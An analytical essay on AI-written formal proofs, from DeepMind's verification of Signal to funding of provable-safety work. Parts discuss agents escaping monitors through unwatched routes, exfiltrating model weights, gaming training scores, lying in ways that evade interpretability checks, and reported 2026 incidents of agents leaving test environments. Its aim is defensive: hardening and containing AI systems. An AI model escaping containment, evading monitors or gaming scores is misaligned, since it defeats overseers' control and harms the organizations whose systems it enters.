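*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists the main exclusions as group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels, such as the time a calculation takes. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but DeepMind didn't examine its software. The omission of key generation is significant because every theorem would still hold if a phone picked its secret keys with a faulty random-number generator, yet an attacker could guess those keys.

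The proof also makes assumptions about the low-level cryptographic functions instead of verifying them. Libnanews adds that PQXDH is designed to keep messages secret from quantum computers but still relies on older cryptography to confirm who is at the other end. Tom's Hardware says the proof probably wouldn't catch an app with extra code that copies messages after decrypting them.

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. To check that the system could recognize bad code, the researchers put two previously repaired bugs back into a separate copy. The agents produced a machine-checked proof of insecurity in both cases. This is better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which could mean only that the agents stopped before finding a proof.

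Two bugs are a small sample for estimating what share of possible bugs the specifications cover. If they covered only a third of Signal's past bugs, two picked at random would both be covered one time in nine.

Kohli and Chaudhuri claim that nobody had formally verified the implementation of "a widely deployed protocol like this" before, by any method. How much this claims depends on how broadly "like this" is read. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a summary of Ars Technica's report, notes that the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts, which made the work faster. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, still calls the use of AI agents to turn live code into Lean theorems "a major breakthrough". Kret is not an independent judge, since the code that passed is Signal's, but he knows it better than most reviewers.

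Four weeks is remarkably short for a task of this size, and it makes ARIA's plan for six-week projects look much more realistic. But ARIA's teams have two to four people and a fixed budget, while DeepMind's computing and labour costs are not public. Chaudhuri himself told Wired, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, that there is "a long distance to go" before this can extend to all the world's software.

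The researchers' main lesson, quoted by Tom's Hardware, is that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They spent most of their effort on specifications. They describe writing these for real code as a stress test, and it exposed problems in the published literature. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be setting its own exam.

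### Who needs to buy a prover?

DeepMind's success is awkward for smaller verification companies. Runtime Verification plans to take part in Signal Shot, but DeepMind has already done much of the protocol work at no charge to Signal. DeepMind is also releasing its specifications and proofs, which others can build on.

Specialized provers may be losing their technical advantage too. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a related system that proved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. Its most elaborate version combined a language model with a purpose-built prover and an evolutionary search. In a later comparison, the simplest version, a general language model that rewrites its proof whenever Lean reports an error, also solved all nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest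 ones.

The Decoder reports a computing cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each of the 353 attempts, the nine solutions cost about $11,800 each. That is cheap for a problem that had been open for 56 years, but a customer who needs one particular theorem can't spread the risk of failure across hundreds of problems.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026), which doesn't come from a company, reports that parallel coding agents translated the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original took six person-years, but the agents had a finished program and proof to copy. As with the vericoding benchmark, people still have to check that the translation didn't weaken any theorems.

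Some of the richest potential customers already formally verify their own software. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company uses Lean and Aeneas to verify new algorithms for the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure. Apple has published its method for verifying corecrypto, the cryptographic library used across its products.

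In a 2026 talk, summarized in *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), a principal at Galois argued that proof will become affordable for more than critical security systems. If he is right, verification companies will have to make money from the work that remains expensive. They could help a bank or hospital decide what its software must do, and maintain the proofs as the software changes. Galois has decades of experience with clients of this kind, which may be worth more than a high score on mathematics problems.

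### "Hallucination-free" and "verified"

Harmonic has promoted Aristotle as free of hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. The claim is reasonable for a Lean proof that passes a sound kernel, but it doesn't cover the translation of the user's question into Lean or an explanation of the proof in English.

In November 2025 Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124, and some early reports treated the problem as solved. The proof was correct, but mathematicians then pointed out that the wording in the public database described an easier question than an earlier formulation, which remained open. Outsiders found the discrepancy quickly because the problem was famous, but few people would look that closely at a specification for a company's billing software.

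Errors in definitions can be cruder. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes a library that researchers built with agents based on Claude and GPT. In one early protocol, the AI calculated Alice and Bob's shared key from both of their strings, although neither of them had both. Lean could check theorems about this protocol, but nobody could have carried it out. Human reviewers caught the mistake. Stanford's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) calls a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof, because it gives people false confidence.

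Headlines also tend to use "verified" to claim more than researchers do. Tom's Hardware calls seL4 and CompCert "bulletproof" in practical terms, at least for the inputs they control, although both have well-documented gaps in what their proofs cover. Many readers will likewise overestimate the Signal result, taking it to mean that their messages are safe on their own phones.

Outsiders can test such claims when the Lean proofs are published, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the proofs and read the theorem statements. DeepMind's release should make this possible for Signal. Automated Reasoning checks are harder to assess from outside. A shop can inspect its own rules and individual results, but it would have to label a large sample by hand to learn how often the translation fails on its customers' questions.

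Customers want different things from these products. The Ethereum Foundation is buying protection against a bug that could undermine every proof a machine produces, and Signal's users benefit from a similar kind of security. Kohli suggested to Wired that banks and other companies that depend on error-free software could one day tell their customers they had proved certain properties of it. Mathematicians who use Aristotle mostly want to prove theorems sooner. Even for security buyers, the improvement is largely in productivity. Experts could already verify small cryptographic programs, but too slowly for most budgets.

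The two aims can conflict in answer checking. When the solver can't decide whether an answer is right, the shop has to ask the customer another question or have an employee spend a few minutes on it. Amazon lets customers choose how closely the repeated translations must agree. A lower threshold lets more answers through without human help, but also more mistranslations. A shop that bought the checks to save on staff will be tempted to lower it.

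## How the provable-safety programmes fit into AI alignment research

A proof about Signal's code doesn't show how the AI that wrote the proof would behave on other tasks. Most alignment researchers work on that behaviour. They want advanced AI systems to act as people intend, including in untested situations. Their main methods are training, evaluation, interpretability and monitoring, and formal proof has played only a small part in any of them.

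### What a proof could add to each method

Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the network to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People, other AI models or automatic tests assign the scores, and a model can learn to score well on any of these without doing the job properly. A proof checker is much harder to fool. Singh and Chawla argue in *Position* that formal methods should guide how training changes a model and also establish properties of the finished model. This suits code and mathematics, where people can specify what counts as success. There is no such specification for honesty, and a high score on proofs wouldn't be evidence of it, because a dishonest model could earn the same score.

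Evaluators try to find out what a trained model can do and what it tends to do. To show that a model can break into a bank's computers, they only need to see it succeed once in a realistic copy of them. The record of that attack works like a certificate, since it may be hard to obtain but is easy to check. To show that the model can't do it, they would have to cover every prompt, tool and follow-up question, which nobody can do for a language model. A proof could still help with the testing equipment, for example by establishing that the scoring program applies its rules correctly and that an agent can't edit its score.

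Interpretability researchers look inside a network for the mechanisms behind its answers. If they found a quantity that is usually high when a model writes something false, a verifier might one day prove that it stays above 0.9 for a whole set of inputs. Researchers have already certified similar bounds on attention in the first layers of GPT-2. Experiments would still have to test whether the quantity tracks lying, and a model might learn to lie in a way that leaves it low.

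Proof has more to offer monitoring, in which a second AI or a person checks an agent's actions and blocks the harmful ones. Suppose a monitor recognizes 99% of harmful actions, but 5% of them take a route that it doesn't watch. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%.

A monitor with a tenth of the errors would lower this only to 5.1%, while closing the unwatched route would lower it to 1% with the same monitor. An agent looking for a way out would probably use an unwatched route far more than 5% of the time. A proof can show that a system has no such route, at least within the model of the system. Once the route is closed, any further improvement has to come from a more accurate monitor, which is an ordinary machine-learning problem.

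Proofs are also relevant to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI whose work is too fast or too difficult for people to check directly. ARIA hopes that a small human team can steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. The Signal proof illustrates how much less people might have to read, since it had about 250 lines that nobody had to read for every line that people had to trust. But proofs reduce the reading only when the work produces something a machine can check, so people supervising an agent that negotiates a contract or advises a minister would have as much to read as before.

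### Two theories of how proofs reduce the risk

The older theory is that proofs should constrain the AI itself. The reading list in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which describes the field the agency wanted to fund, includes Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, work on verified AI, and a branch-and-bound method for verifying neural networks. ARIA's gatekeeper plan of February 2024 also followed this theory.

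The newer theory is that proofs should be used to harden the software and hardware around the AI. If attackers can use AI to find every security flaw in a hospital's computers, defenders should remove those flaws first. This doesn't require anyone to understand the AI or to define harm in general.

Statements from the past year show how far the emphasis has shifted to the newer theory. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher, then at RAND and now head of ARIA, and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services discussed how formal methods could protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, although they also covered guardrails for AI agents. ARIA's thesis of May 2026 made societal resilience the programme's main aim. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*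 (2026) asks whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". This question concerns servers, compilers and chips, whereas the coalition's 2024 paper was mostly about verifying what an AI does.

The following month, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field of AI security, ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It gives two reasons for interest in verification: AI agents may act in ways that people can't fully monitor, and AI coding tools may make verification affordable for components where it was previously too expensive. It also acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk.

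On 27 August, RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) called for urgent coordination. The report draws on conversations with more than two dozen experts in academia, industry and government. It proposes a series of technical meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, to produce guidance for infrastructure operators who want to start assessing their software with AI. This effort is broader than formal verification, and many operators will probably need to find out what software they run before anyone can prove anything about it.

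Clark Barrett, who helped write the guaranteed-safe AI paper and the first well-known verifier for neural networks, has moved in the same direction. According to Metz, he is now co-chief executive of &Truth, a new Palo Alto company that aims to verify the world's software with Lean. "It is possible to do something that was not possible before," Barrett told him. Metz cautions that software is messier than mathematics, and that even a verified application may behave in ways its designers didn't anticipate once real people use it.

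The older theory still has active supporters, including Singh and Chawla, the university groups that verify neural networks, and LawZero, whose Scientist AI is meant to supervise other systems. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson's critical essay, Omohundro defends the theory by arguing that people should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to verify whatever they have already built. He cites the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. An engineer can avoid the problem by allowing only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, so that every program she writes will stop.

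This is a good answer for new controllers and gatekeepers. It helps less with language models, because nobody designed them to be verifiable and companies already depend on them. Omohundro himself expects the transition to provably safe replacements to be very hard and possibly to involve loss of life.

### Verifying the machinery that runs a model

The newer theory covers both the public's computers and the computers AI companies use to run their models. Work on the companies' computers is closer to alignment research, because the security measures that keep thieves from reaching a model can also contain the model.

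One of ARIA's cybersecurity projects, Keystone, works on this machinery. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that researchers from Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL want machine-checked proofs about the software that serves a language model to its users. On paper, a language model is a mathematical function from a text to the probabilities of the next word. Real servers add tricks to calculate this function quickly:

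- **Prefix caching** stores the calculations for an opening that many conversations share, so that the server doesn't have to repeat them.
- **Paged attention** splits the working memory of each conversation into small blocks, which can go wherever the chip has room.
- **Continuous batching** lets new requests join a group that the chip is already processing.

These tricks put different users' data close together. If the server mixed up two blocks, part of one customer's medical history could influence another customer's answer. The Keystone team wants to prove that the fast server "refines" the plain function, which means that the server can give only answers the function allows. A complete proof would rule out such mix-ups for any number of users and any order of requests.

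The specification needs some care even here. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

Batching can change the order of additions, so the team has to decide which small numerical differences are acceptable. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that can change the rest of the answer. A proof about answers also wouldn't cover how long they take. Prefix caching speeds up the processing of a repeated opening, so an attacker might learn from the response time that somebody else had sent the same text.

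Even a perfectly verified server will transmit a deceptive model's outputs unchanged. Keystone would still be useful to alignment researchers, because when they evaluate a model, they assume the server is running that model.

A verified server could also limit how much data leaves the building. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that define it, take up one terabyte, and a proof shows that the only gateway never passes more than 100 megabytes a day. A thief, or the model itself, would need about 27 years to send them all out. If the company serves a thousand customers who each receive a megabyte a day, the limit has to rise to a gigabyte, and the time falls to less than three years. The limit also doesn't protect small secrets such as passwords, which fit into a single message.

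RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies this idea to the design of an entire data centre. The design keeps features to a minimum and uses formal methods for the most important components, down to the circuits. RAND believes that organizations could build such centres today with proven technology. The centres would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its models every few weeks and serves millions of people would find it hard to work under those restrictions.

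### Did the escapes of 2026 create demand for proof?

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and entered other organizations' computers. There is little sign so far that these incidents created the interest in verified barriers, though such a barrier seems the obvious remedy. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, which now pays for work on containing AI agents, came out in May, before the disclosures. RAND presents its data centre as a design for a few sensitive uses, not as a response to the incidents.

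A proof would also help prevent only some kinds of escape. A proof about the software that isolates an agent could prevent the agent from escaping through a bug in that software. But if an engineer mistakenly leaves a test machine connected to the internet, even bug-free isolation software will let the agent through, because it is configured to allow the connection.

Laboratories could include configurations in the proof. A tool like Resolute, which traced the routes through DARPA's helicopter software, could block an AI evaluation from starting until it had shown that the test network had no route to the internet. But many agents need outside services to do useful work, and the proof would then have to cover what they can do with each service. This would be difficult to specify for a website where anyone can publish code.

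### What the laboratories prove, and about what

AI companies have published proofs mostly about other people's software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest effort so far. Anthropic researchers worked with the verification company Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, which is good evidence that proof is useful even for heavily tested code.

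The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) average almost 1.5 million lines per library. Their total length is about 900 times that of the first seL4 proof, which had 200,000 lines. However, length is a poor measure of achievement, because people who write proofs by hand try to keep them short, and a model with a large computing budget has less reason to.

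Anthropic introduces the work by saying the world needs ways to prove code "free of bugs", but it proved something narrower. A library can satisfy a security property, such as never writing outside its own memory, and still return the wrong answer. Anthropic and Theorem both benefit commercially from the result.

None of these theorems is about Claude, and Google DeepMind's theorems about Signal aren't about its own models. A company can instead justify deploying a model with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence, which can support claims that particular safety or containment properties hold. The quality of that evidence depends on whether the proof is sound, the tools are qualified for the purpose,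 and the verified model matches the system people run.

Suppose a company claims that an agent can't send data out of a test environment. The argument could have these parts:

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The isolating software blocks every forbidden connection | Machine-checked proof |
| The configuration forbids the right connections | Automatic check, plus a review by people |
| The monitor notices misuse of permitted connections | Tests with agents that are trying to get out |
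| Staff won't help the agent | Exercises and expert judgement |

If the company estimates that these claims have failure probabilities of 0.01%, 0.5%, 2% and 1%, the chance that at least one is false is at most 3.51%. Replacing the first figure with zero would lower that maximum to 3.5%. A proof therefore adds most to a safety case when the isolating software is among the weakest parts, which may well be true if AI has become very good at finding software vulnerabilities. But a safety case can also include expert surveys, tabletop exercises and forecasts, and a company could build one without any proof.

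### Money and people

The British government supports both kinds of research. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making advanced AI act as intended and offers researchers computing and mentoring. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the project had £27m for some 60 research projects in February 2026. That is an average of about £450,000 per project, while ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects get an average of £2.75m.

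| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | Tools for modelling and proof, with applications |
| Alignment Project | £27m | Alignment research by many methods |
| LawZero | More than $35m | AI that predicts without having goals |
| AI for Math Fund | $18m | Tools and research on AI in mathematics |
| Lean FRO | $10m in gifts of known size | The Lean proof assistant |
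| Harmonic | $120m in one round | A commercial AI prover |
| Axiom | $64m in one round | A commercial AI prover |

ARIA's programme alone is more than twice as large as the Alignment Project, so provable safety is hardly neglected within publicly funded AI safety, at least in Britain. But this comparison leaves out AISI's own staff and the work inside AI companies, which do much of the world's research on training, evaluation and monitoring and rarely publish what they spend on it.

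ARIA helps fund the Alignment Project, and the announced total doesn't separate proof-based projects from the rest, so funding can't simply be totalled separately for proof and alignment. Most of the money for Harmonic and Axiom pays for proofs in mathematics and may never make any AI system safer.

Many of the same people and organizations support both provable safety and wider alignment research. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, was scientific director of ARIA's programme and founded LawZero. Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, is also on the board. Amazon's cloud business backs the Alignment Project, and Amazon gave the Lean FRO the largest gift in its history. Schmidt Sciences has supported the Alignment Project, LawZero and Atlas Computing.

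The proof programmes also have few people. The Lean FRO has 20 engineers, LawZero started with 15 researchers, and ARIA expects a typical team of builders to have two to four people. A few dozen specialists moving to start-ups such as &Truth could therefore noticeably affect the nonprofits, which can't match the salaries or shares that investor-funded companies offer.

### Where should the next pound go?

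Supporters of verification can point to how quickly the effort it requires has fallen. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person with ordinary consumer AI subscriptions took a system from application software to a chip design ready for manufacture in five weeks, with verification of varying strength at every layer. A few years ago, few people would have considered this a job for one person. The author, a specialist in formal methods, concludes that proof now speeds up development, because people can't safely use AI-written code at that pace unless a machine checks it, but doesn't claim that others could repeat the result.

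Proponents can add that this work doesn't depend on solving alignment first. In ARIA's words, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Hardened software also protects a hospital against criminals, foreign governments and a misaligned AI.

The sceptics' best reply is that an intelligent attacker will switch to another route. Suppose half of all dangerous escapes would use software flaws and the other half would use people or bad configurations. Removing every flaw would halve the risk if the agents that would have used one gave up. If 80% of them found another way, the risk would fall by only 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Supporters could answer that persuading an employee is slower than exploiting a bug and gives a monitor more chances to notice. This answer is plausible for today's agents, but it will be harder to rely on as agents become more persuasive.

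Sceptics can also cite other experts' priorities. *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists about the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research. The most promising directions focused on early warning and risk monitoring, and included tests for dangerous capabilities, research on how abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of agents. These areas deal with the AI's own behaviour, which a verified library doesn't change. But the survey doesn't settle the argument, since a proof that nothing bypasses the monitor would help with overseeing agents.

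A further objection is that companies will pay for much of this work anyway. Investors have put far more into AI provers than the Alignment Project has to spend, and Microsoft, Amazon and Apple verify their own code because they need to. Another public grant for a general-purpose prover would therefore add little. The case for public funding is stronger in critical infrastructure. Galois describes millions of lines of old C code and a fragmented set of tools there, and the operators often can't pay for specialists.

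Public money would probably do the most good on work that has no obvious customer, such as verified containment for AI agents, specifications that anyone can reuse, and tool maintenance. ARIA's toolkit will need a new organization to maintain it after 2027. Five engineers at £150,000 a year each could do this for £750,000 a year, less than two average grants from the Alignment Project.
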